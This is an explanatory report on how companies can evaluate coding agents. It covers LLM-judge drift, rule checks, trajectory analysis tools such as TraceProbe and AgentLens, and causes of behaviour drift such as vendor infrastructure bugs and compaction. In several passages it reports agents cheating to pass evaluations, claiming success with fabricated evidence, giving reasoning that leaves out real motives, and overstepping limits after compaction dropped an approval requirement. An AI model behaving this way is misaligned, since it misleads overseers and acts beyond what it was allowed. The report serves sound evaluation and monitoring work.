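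The judge accepted 82% of the labelled sample but only 80% of the other changes, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average, so the human figure comes down a little. The judge's bias cancels out because it affects both rates equally. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a well-chosen weight makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

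| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate, uncorrected | 80% | 78% to 82% |
| Corrected for the judge's errors | 77% | 70% to 84% |
| 200 human labels alone | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 79% | 74% to 83% |

People would have to label about 340 changes to match the precision of the last row without a judge.

The two methods give different estimates when a company reuses old labels. If the agent's true accuracy falls to 60% the next month and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge accepts 69% of changes. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 60%, but prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 72%, because it assumes that the labelled sample came from the same population as the new work. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs fresh labels each month, while the correction needs the judge's error rates to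 stay stable.

### How a judge creates false drift

Suppose the judge's vendor updates its model, and the new version accepts 85% of correct changes and 20% of wrong ones. The agent is as accurate as before, but the acceptance rate drops from 80% to 70%. If the acceptance rate is corrected with the judge's old error rates, the agent's estimated accuracy falls even further, from 77% to 62%.

Updating a judge model can make its grading harsher or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes on essay scoring. All five changed the judge's severity, but the direction varied even within one model family. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three upgrades of judges that score research proposals. One new version was more lenient. Another gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still varied appropriately between proposals.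 The same version could still tell good from bad in a code-review test, so a company has to test a new judge on its own kind of work.

Editing the judge's prompt has similar effects. The first remedy is to pin the exact model version and save the prompt with every grade. This only postpones the problem, because providers retire old versions and may update models without notice (*LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, 2025).

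The second remedy is to regrade a stored sample regularly. The stored work never changes, so a clear shift in its grades must come from the judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this on chatbot answers and summaries, using 200 stored items with human labels and regrading one of them for every five new items. After a real switch between two Gemini models, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 new items. With 50 stored items, regraded a quarter as often, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each kind of text.

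When a company has to switch judges, Zhang and Yang suggest first testing the new judge on about 200 gradings of stored work. If it can't distinguish good work from bad, the company shouldn't use it. If it ranks the work differently from the old judge, the company should regrade its old work with the new judge before comparing months. If all the scores have only moved up or down, recalibrating them is enough.

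A stored sample can't reveal every problem. If engineers repeatedly adjust the agent's system prompt and keep the changes that raise the judge's scores, the agent may start writing the reassuring comments and tidy tests that the judge favours. The acceptance rate then rises while accuracy stays the same. The grades on the stored work don't change, because that work predates the new style.

The mix of work can also change. If agents start to handle database migrations, the judge's error rates measured on small bug fixes may no longer apply. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for any loss of agreement between a fixed judge and people as the cases change. In both situations, people can detect the problem only by labelling recent work themselves.

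### Where simple rules do better

A short script can check some things without a language model judge, such as whether the full test suite ran after the last edit, whether the patch touches a protected folder, or whether the agent used a forbidden command. The script costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, and the agent's confident wording doesn't affect that result.

In Mohammadi's tests, eight fixed rules caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. They missed all the invented promises because none of them checked the agent's reply. They also missed every case in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. An extra rule that required the agent to call tools in a fixed order caught all 50 of these cases, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that had passed the original rules.

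Rules that allow only one route or result can reject good work. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic grading with experts' labels on more than 1,300 runs by web agents, and found that the benchmarks' own rules rejected many runs that the experts considered successful. Rules are therefore most useful for requirements that hold however an agent does the task, such as "run the tests after the last edit". A rule such as "read the policy before the order" may not meet that condition.

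## What does the process show that the output does not?

A rule such as "run the tests after the last edit" checks how an agent worked, while the tests check what it delivered. If the patch is right, a company may reasonably ask why it should care how the agent produced it.

### The case for checking only the output

The company asked for the output, and customers keep or lose access because of the code that went live, however many files the agent read before writing it. Checking only the output also leaves the agent free to choose its method, and sound methods vary widely. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,136 successful runs on 47 bug-fixing tasks with other successful runs on the same tasks. About 53% took an orderly route that overlapped only partly with the others. A company that insisted on the usual route would have rejected about half of the patches that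 passed.

Mistakes during a run are also weak evidence that its result is wrong. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work through a command line and found that 71% of 610 successful runs had recovered from at least one error. A tidy process can also end in a wrong patch, as it did in the subscription fix.

### What the output leaves out

An output score can be meaningless unless someone knows how the agent obtained it. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not consider these figures robust, but the gap between them comes from how evaluators count cheating,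 which they can't identify from a passing score.

When a company tests an agent by replaying an old incident, only the record of what the agent read shows whether it worked out the cause or found it in the original incident report.

Some harmful actions leave no mark on the output. If the subscription agent had downloaded the whole customer table to look at some real expiry dates, the patch would be identical. Many of the repaired runs in Wang and colleagues' experiment also included unsafe operations.

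The output also doesn't show wasted work. In one run that Sahoo and colleagues describe, GPT-4.1 fixed a one-line bug in Django, a web framework, and passed the tests at step 43. It then took 57 more steps, mostly rereading the same folders. The whole run used 2.6 million tokens.

The process can also contain evidence of failure before any output exists. Zhao and colleagues had people annotate 1,184 failed runs. In half of the runs, the error that decided the result had occurred by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In one run, a command to enter the project's folder failed without an error message. The agent then built a website in the wrong place, and nothing looked wrong until it tried to commit its work at step 23.

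The annotators identified these errors with hindsight, and an automatic monitor rarely detects them in time to stop a run. The agents used models from 2025, so agents built on newer models may fail at different points.

### How TraceProbe turns a log into evidence

A company can't read every trajectory, and different harnesses write logs in different formats. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceProbe, which analyses trajectories by fixed rules. A language model adds some optional labels, but the main results don't depend on them.

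TraceProbe first converts every log into the same format. It labels each step as one of nine types of action: reading a file, writing a file, searching, running a command, planning, navigating, fetching, starting a sub-agent or reasoning. It also records the action's target, such as a file's path within the repository, so that it can match the same file across runs that took place in different folders.

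Next, it labels what became of each action:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Survived | An edit is still in place at the end of the run |
| Reverted | A later edit to the same file overwrote it |
| Failed | The action did not succeed |
| Justified | The agent read or searched a relevant file, or ran a check |
| Off-anchor | The agent read or searched a file outside the relevant set |
| Recorded | A step that doesn't touch the code, such as updating a plan, succeeded |

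None of these labels means that an action was correct. The extra day in the subscription patch "survived".

On a benchmark, the relevant files are those that the project's own fix changed. Real work has no known fix, so TraceProbe would instead infer which files are relevant from the agent's surviving edits and from links in tests and imports. For the subscription run, this could miss the file that defines when a contract ends, which the agent should have read.

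The tool then looks for named patterns with exact definitions. A *search loop*, for example, is ten or more searches or file reads with no edit or test in between. The subscription run contains none of the patterns that indicate trouble. The agent made only four searches and reads before it ran the tests, and all the tests passed after its last edit.

Finally, TraceProbe can align two runs. It finds the longest series of matching actions that occur in the same order in both, and then examines what is left over. Two actions match if their type, target and effect are compatible. Here is a shortened, invented comparison between the subscription run and a correct run on the same task:

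```
correct run                        subscription run
search "expiry"                =   search "expiry"
read   billing/expiry.py       =   read   billing/expiry.py
read   billing/contract.py         –
read   billing/access.py       =   read   billing/access.py
–                                  read   tests/test_expiry.py
edit   billing/expiry.py       =   edit   billing/expiry.py
edit   tests/test_expiry.py    =   edit   tests/test_expiry.py
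run    all tests: pass         =   run    all tests: pass
```

The unmatched line for `billing/contract.py` points to the cause of the error. TraceProbe compares file paths, not the text of the change, so it matches the two edits to `billing/expiry.py` even though one calculates midnight in each customer's time zone and the other adds a day. The comparison also requires a correct run, which a company seldom has for a new bug.

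### What 2,500 runs revealed about failure

Shu and colleagues ran all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once in each of five settings. These were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenCode, an open-source harness, with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. Success rates ranged from 64.2% to 78.4%.

A success rate does not show how an agent reached its solution. Two agents solved the same task from pytest, a testing tool. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 took 10 steps with no failed actions, while OpenCode with GLM-5 took 49 steps and had to recover from repeated failures.

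Most of the named patterns say little about why a run failed:

| Pattern | Successful runs | Failed runs | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34.2% | 67.6% |
| Reading one file three times within ten actions, without editing it | 34.0% | 44.7% | 25.5% | 51.6% |
| Repeatedly rereading a file after edits that failed or did not last | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.4% | 13.8% |
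| No recognised check after the last edit, within the final five actions | 63.2% | 58.2% | 60.1% | 63.1% |
| Claiming success without a successful check after the last edit | 7.6% | 9.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Search loops are the clearest warning sign, but a weak one. Based on these percentages, about 1,130 of the 2,500 runs contained a search loop, and 34% of those failed, compared with 27% of all runs. A reviewer who examined only those runs would find that about two-thirds produced a successful patch.

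Task difficulty may explain much of that gap. Search loops occurred in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks, which take a person less than 15 minutes, and in 67.6% of runs on hard tasks, which take more than an hour. Agents failed in 15% of the easy runs and 60% of the hard ones. Search loops may therefore be a sign of a hard task rather than the cause of the failure.

The figures on missing checks need particular caution. TraceProbe detected a successful check in fewer than 5% of runs in every setting. That seems implausibly low for agents that routinely run tests, so its rules probably miss many successful checks. Khan and K S had the same difficulty with logs from one developer's workstation.

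Shu and colleagues also conclude that an agent's choice of files is too coarse a measure to separate successful runs from failed ones. In every setting, at least 97.8% of runs opened at least one of the files that the real fix had changed, and 82% to 86% edited all of them, so many runs failed despite finding the right files.

The alignments give more mixed evidence. Where Codex and OpenCode both used GPT-5.4, 95% of failed runs differed from a successful run in their choice of files. This does little to explain the failures, because the two agents also differed in 93% of cases when the comparison was not restricted to failed runs. With Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenCode, the figure was 38.5% for failed runs and 18.6% without that restriction. File choice was therefore somewhat informative for that pair, although the 38.5% is based on only 52 comparisons.

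When two agents shared a harness but used different models, only 17% to 20% of failed runs worked on different functions (named blocks of code within a file) from the successful run. Most of the others had presumably reached the right functions but written the wrong code, and a record of actions can't explain that kind of failure. The failed runs that did turn to different functions typically did so about 20 steps before they ended, which someone can see only by comparing them with successful runs on the same task.

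The patterns also transfer poorly. Shu and colleagues applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Search loops were again more common in failed runs, but five of the eight rule-based patterns reversed their association with failure, although one of the five had originally been almost equally common in failed and successful runs. For instance, claiming success without a successful check was now slightly more common in successful runs. Faulty tests mislabel some runs as successes or failures, which may have made these comparisons less reliable.

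Some patterns depend mainly on the harness. On the same SWE-bench Pro tasks with the same model, 49.6% of Claude Code's runs made at least five edits without first recording a plan, compared with 0.4% of OpenCode's. A company that switched from OpenCode to Claude Code would see this pattern become much more common without any loss of accuracy. Such patterns are useful for deciding which runs a person should read first, but not for grading individual runs.

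### Patches that pass despite a flawed process

Sahoo and colleagues instead look for flaws in runs that succeeded. Their tool, AgentLens, combines several successful runs on a task into a map of known routes, leaving out the run it is about to score. It labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. A run scores higher, out of 100, for covering the known steps and for moving from exploration through editing to testing, and lower for going backwards and retrying blindly. They call a successful run that scores below 47 a "Lucky Pass".

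Of the 1,136 successful runs, 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes. The rate varied from 1 of 196 successful runs with Claude Opus 4.5 to 26 of 112 with GPT-4.1. AgentLens sorts them automatically into five groups:

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent repeated similar attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | The tests did not cover what was missing |
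| Short and unverified | 19 | The agent made a quick edit and stopped without testing it |
| Valid alternative | 15 | The agent took a sound but unusual route |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent kept searching for a long time without focus |

The 15 valid alternatives aren't flawed, and leaving them out lowers the rate to 9.4%. In 57 of the 122 runs, AgentLens found no verification.

Three models passed the same task, a bug in the Python library Requests, in different ways. GPT-4o located the faulty call, corrected it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes, for a score of 88. Claude Opus 4.6 edited the right place but stopped after four steps without testing anything, for a score of 33. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug, but its trajectory shows no edit to the library. Either the benchmark's tests would have passed without a fix or the log missed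 an edit, and the pass result alone would not have revealed this measurement problem.

"Lucky" is still a strong word for a passing run with a low score, because a quick, untested edit by a capable model may be right for good reasons. Sahoo and colleagues set the cutoff at the point that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, not by asking people which processes were unsound. They did check the tool's labels for individual actions against those of five engineers and two language models, and the tool agreed with the consensus 93.8% of the time. However, this doesn't establish that patches from Lucky Passes contain more faults than other patches.

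Simple counts of inefficiency would be misleading here. Redundant steps appeared in 57.2% of the highest-scoring runs but 24.6% of the Lucky Passes, because thorough runs tend to be longer. A company that penalised every repeated step would therefore mostly penalise careful work. Blind retries were about equally common in both groups, but each one wasted 11.4 steps in Lucky Passes and 2.7 in the highest-scoring runs.

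### Equal success rates, different habits

A company that compares two agents, or two versions of one agent, by success rate alone can miss large differences in how they work. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs on recent tasks from public repositories. It found 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness, used different models and had success rates within one percentage point of each other.

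The researchers compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code and the number of tests run. All 60 pairs differed clearly on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three. To check that these differences weren't ordinary variation between runs, they split each agent's runs into two random halves and compared those. The halves differed on three or more measures in only 0.8% of cases.

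Changing a setting can have a similar effect. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code inspected its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at low reasoning effort and in 66.8% at the highest level they tested. An agent's habits, such as this check or the number of reads per edit, could therefore change even if its accuracy stayed the same.

These measures don't show which agent is better, and they depend on software that interprets thousands of different commands. The researchers' software matched the consensus of six language models on the main purpose of 82.4% of actions, and less often on which kind of file an action affected. Two agents with equal success rates may also have solved different tasks, which could explain part of the difference in how they worked.

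### Written reasoning as evidence

Agents often write text before they act. The subscription agent might have written, "Access ends at midnight UTC, so one more day will cover California." That sentence would expose the faulty assumption more directly than its actions would. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the clue that GPT-5.2 had memorised an answer also came from its reasoning.

But a model's written reasoning can give a plausible explanation for an action while leaving out the consideration that drove it.

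Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, tested whether agents' own accounts help to predict success. For each of 289 runs, the method found the most similar other run and predicted the same result. It measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

| Basis for finding a similar run | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Recorded actions (three methods) | 0.26 to 0.35 |
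| The agent's description of what it did | 0.18 |
| The agent's plan | 0.16 |
| Random choice | 0.13 to 0.24 |

The written accounts did no better than chance, and the recorded actions did somewhat better, though none of the scores is high. Oderinwale also measured how closely agents' accounts matched their recorded actions. Claude 4 scored 0.50, slightly less than the 0.54 it scored when the accounts were shuffled between runs. Both results come from older models, so they don't establish how well current models' accounts match their actions.

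In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is, broadly, how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from evidence such as its reasoning. A company that relies on reading its agents' reasoning may therefore lose some of that evidence when it upgrades the model, even if its other records stay the same.

An agent's closing message needs the same caution. Zhao and colleagues found that 26% of failed runs claimed success using fabricated evidence, usually after the run had become unrecoverable. The benchmark's tests exposed those runs, but a company often has no test that can settle whether a run succeeded. It can then compare each claim with the log. If the agent writes "I checked the contract terms" and the log shows that it never opened the contract file, the company should believe the log, provided the log is complete. The company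 should also investigate any statement that reveals a problem, but reasoning that looks sound is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Matching the check to the failure

Checking either an agent's output or its process requires knowing what the agent was supposed to do. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read partial trajectories and judge whether each run was already beyond recovery. Among runs that failed because the agent ignored a stated requirement, the model recognised 3% when given only the task's name and 22% when also given the requirements.

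| Failure | Tests and review of the output | Recorded actions | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch breaks something that the tests cover | Detect it | Reveal it only if the agent ran those tests | May mention it |
| The agent misunderstood the request and wrote a test to match | Miss it unless the reviewer knows the rule | May show that the agent never opened a key file | May state the wrong assumption |
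| The agent edited the right function but wrote the wrong code | Detect it if a test or reviewer covers that case | Usually look normal | May reveal the mistake |
| The patch is right, but the agent never tested it | Miss it | Show it, if the rules recognise every kind of test | May claim a test that never ran |
| The agent cheated to get a passing result | Often miss it | Often show it, if the log includes what the agent read and ran | Sometimes reveals it, but may leave it out |
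| The agent did something outside its task and then undid it | Miss it | Show it | May leave it out |
| The agent wasted hours or tokens | Miss it | Show it, though some repetition is careful work | Rarely helps |
| The agent claimed success after failing | Detect it if a suitable test exists | Can contradict the claim | May repeat the false claim |
| A script did something that the harness did not log | Detect it only if it affected the output | Miss it | May mention it |

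## Why does an agent's behaviour drift?

In the earlier example, a company's agents ran the full test suite far less often in August than in June. Language models don't wear out with use. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same until the vendor releases a new version, so a change this large has a cause that someone can look for. The cause may lie in any of seven places:

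| Where the change occurs | Possible cause of the fall in testing | Recorded field that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor points a general name at a newer version | Model that answered, for each call |
| Serving infrastructure | Some of the vendor's servers run the model with a faulty setting | Cloud platform and time of each call; only the vendor knows which server answered |
| Harness | An update lowers the default reasoning effort | Harness version, reasoning setting, hash of the system prompt |
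| Tools and permissions | The agent loses permission to start the test database | Tool versions, list of tools, permission settings |
| Repository and instructions | Someone deletes "run all tests" from the project's instruction file | Repository commit at the start of the run |
| Mix of tasks | More of the bugs are spelling mistakes in help pages | Type of task, assigned before the run |
| Users' habits | Engineers stop runs as soon as they see a patch | Length of session, who ended the run, anonymous team identifier |

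Replacing a model can change an agent's behaviour even if its success rate stays the same, as Badertdinov and Golubev showed with pairs of agents. A run may also use more than one model, which is another reason to record the model for each call. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports Reddit users' claims that Claude Code passes work to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expect, and that this is visible only in verbose logs.

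### Serving infrastructure: three bugs in August 2025

Vendors run each model on many servers, and users can't tell from the model's name whether a particular server is working properly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and early September 2025.

The first began on 5 August. Anthropic's routing software sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that the company was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, which made the answers worse. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

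About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who made 45 requests, or about three median Copilot sessions, would have a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The actual errors were more concentrated because the routing was "sticky". A wrong server that had answered one request was likely to answer the follow-ups too, so one engineer could be affected repeatedly while colleagues noticed nothing.

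The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code.

The third bug appeared when engineers rewrote the code that selects each token and removed an old workaround they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The fault occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

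Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from ordinary variation and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message and fix it. The patch still passes, and the extra steps appear only in the trajectory. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and nobody immediately connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's routing change.

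Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of ordinary unit tests and by a plan that simply relied more on evaluations.

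A customer's records would have shown the same model name and harness throughout. The most useful field would have been the platform. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two bugs didn't affect those platforms. A company that used Sonnet 4 both directly and through Bedrock could therefore have noticed that only the direct service had got worse.

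OpenAI searched for a similar explanation in October 2025, after complaints about Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large cause. The team tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them. It also found a sampling bug that could make the model switch languages mid-answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

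Unlike its customers, the Codex team could link each request to the cluster and hardware that answered it. It trained models to relate these fields, along with the software version, operating system, time of day and subscription plan, to user retention. Retention is an indirect measure of quality, since people also leave for reasons such as price, but the data supported the hardware finding.

### Harness: three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

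Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a later series of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Most of them kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

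The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has access to its reasons for each edit. Anthropic meant to clear this reasoning once, after an hour without activity, to make old sessions quicker to resume. The bug instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools.

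This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and the company's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so short tests never triggered it. An unrelated internal experiment also made it hard to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

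Afterwards, Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests the reviewer needs wider context, although a test on one known bug doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound code.

The third change was a system prompt instruction to curb Opus 4.7's tendency to write at length. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and the instruction went live on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't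 say what that evaluation measured or how much the result varied between runs.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline. Two were in effect from 26 March to 7 April, and none from 11 to 15 April. But the fix for the reasoning bug came in a new version of Claude Code, so engineers who delayed the update would have kept the bug for longer. The company could have identified their runs by logging the harness version, and detected the first change by logging the reasoning setting. It could have detected the third by logging a hash of the system prompt, if it could capture the prompt that Claude Code sent.

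Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly the same build as customers. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might trade quality for something else.

Both of these accounts come from the company whose product had failed, and outsiders can't check the routing figures or the internal tests. Some customers also dispute the later account. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that an AI director at the chip maker AMD, after analysing her company's logs, dated the decline to February, before the first change that Anthropic names. A Reddit user cited by InfoQ claimed that the word limit was still in the prompt after the company said it had been withdrawn.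 Complaints alone don't settle such disputes. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse in 2023, and OpenAI denied any significant change.

### Tools, permissions and the repository

An agent's behaviour can also change because the commands it runs start to work differently. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a security change in the version of Codex that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025. The change altered the environment variables, the settings that a program inherits when it starts, for commands that the agent ran. According to Fitch, some tools then fell back to other behaviour without an obvious error, and only on certain setups. OpenAI's investigation that month didn't identify the problem. Fitch reported it in January 2026, and links to a fix.

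This is one user's account, but it points to a gap in most traces, which would miss a change in a tool's environment if its name and version stayed the same. A company could detect such a change by recording a hash of the environment variables that each command receives, which avoids storing any passwords they contain.

The repository can change an agent's behaviour too. *ContextCov* (2026) gives two reasons why agents break a project's written rules. They may overlook a rule, or they may copy a pattern that is common in the surrounding code. The examples come from exploratory conversations about one large repository, so they don't show how often either happens. Copying could spread mistakes, because an agent that adds code in a forbidden style gives later agents another example to follow. An engineer who suspects that changes in the repository have affected the agent can give the August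 agent the same task on the June and August versions of the code and compare the results.

### Drift within a long run

An agent drifts within a run when it handles later steps worse than earlier ones. A higher failure rate on long runs doesn't by itself show drift, because long runs fail more often than short ones even if the agent never gets worse. At 99% success per step, a run of 100 steps that must all succeed will succeed 37% of the time.

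Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, kept the wording of 15 office tasks fixed and enlarged the environment in which agents carried them out. One task was to collect exam dates from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet, with more courses and more irrelevant messages each time. Each percentage below comes from 75 attempts:

| Text the agent would need to read | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
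|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 96.0% | 72.0% |
| 32,000 tokens | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| 128,000 tokens | 34.0% | 38.7% |
| 256,000 tokens | 14.7% | 21.3% |

With more text, agents forgot earlier instructions, altered facts and stopped exploring before they had seen everything. The last figure for Claude is partly due to truncation, because its context window held only 200,000 tokens. More courses also mean more dates to find and copy correctly, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length. Newer models have replaced both models tested.

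Researchers disagree about what causes the decline. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added random text to agents' tasks, and 200,000 tokens of it lowered one model's performance on harmless tasks by 10 percentage points. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not reduce a small model's accuracy at looking up a fact, but added text in the same format as the fact did. If that also holds for large models, a log full of near-identical configuration files would lower accuracy more than an equally long log of unrelated text.

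*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the history. Nine models carried out the same sequences of small operations, such as updating account balances, with the full history and with a shortened one. As the sequences grew, success fell faster with the shortened history, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the length of the history were the problem. The share of correct steps also fell, from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. That doesn't prove that the models were getting worse, because an early mistake in a balance makes every later balance wrong. The tasks were artificial, and most of the models were small or old.

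Instructions can also lose their effect while they are still in the context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an instruction to always run the tests after editing code, much like the rule in the June and August example. The paper reports that such rules lost influence in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, so its harness was made to repeat the relevant rule when the agent needed it. It gives no rate for the failure.

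*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured the effect in a scripted debugging session. The model had to follow eight formatting rules, some requiring items such as an incident number and others forbidding items such as bullet points. With 20 extra tool descriptions in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number every time. Monitoring only the required items would have missed this decline.

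The pattern isn't universal. One of the four models with detailed results, Gemma 4 31B, hardly ever broke a rule. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), which tested instructions within single responses, found nearly the reverse. Models kept to bans on commas or particular words, but often forgot instructions to do something at the end of the response. Gamage notes that nobody has tested whether bans with real consequences, such as "never reveal a password", fade as fast as bans on bullet points. A company therefore has to test the rules it cares about, at the session lengths its engineers reach.

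Compaction can remove an instruction altogether. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped their limits in 87% of cases when the summary of the conversation left the limits out, and in none when the summary kept them. One summary kept the available remedy and the goal of restoring a production service, but dropped the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an example in which compaction at a fixed interval interrupted the agent's reasoning and erased four facts it had already verified.

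Tibo reports that Codex performed worse the more often a session's history had been compacted, and that the share of sessions with compaction was growing. To find out whether compaction explains why agents run fewer tests, a company needs to record each compaction and the amount of text in the context at each model call. It can then check whether agents skip tests mainly in long sessions or after compaction.

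### The "agent drift" paper

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much more dramatic figures, which vendors' articles often repeat. They include a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems, three times as many human interventions, and detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions.

All of these figures come from simulation, not from deployed agents. Rath simulated 847 workflows, modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and generated the labels for correct work synthetically, so the results depend on the simulation's assumptions. The paper's limitations section could mislead readers about where the data came from, because it refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months.

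The comparison is also partly circular. Rath classifies systems as drifting or stable using an index of 12 measures, including the rate of human intervention, and then reports that drifting systems need more human intervention. The index may still be useful as a list of things to record, such as which tools agents choose and in what order. No data from real use supports its thresholds or the claimed 81.5% reduction in drift from three remedies.

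### When the work changes and the agent does not

A change in the mix of tasks can look exactly like a decline in the agent. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, examined 7,156 agent pull requests in public repositories. Projects accepted 82.1% of those for documentation and 66.1% of those for new features. Suppose a company's agent has exactly these rates in both June and August, but engineers give it more features to build:

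| | June: proposed | June: accepted | August: proposed | August: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 700 | 575 (82.1%) | 300 | 246 (82.1%) |
| New features | 300 | 198 (66.1%) | 700 | 463 (66.1%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 773 (77.3%) | 1,000 | 709 (70.9%) |

The overall rate falls by more than six percentage points, although the agent is as good as before at both kinds of work. Even if both rates had risen by August, to 84% for documentation and 69% for features, the total would have been 73.5%, still lower than in June. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) describes a real case in agents' pull requests, where the pattern within individual agents was the opposite of the pattern for all agents combined.

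Applying the August rates to the June mix makes the two months comparable. With the improved rates, this gives 0.70 × 84% + 0.30 × 69% = 79.5%, which correctly shows a gain on June's 77.3%.

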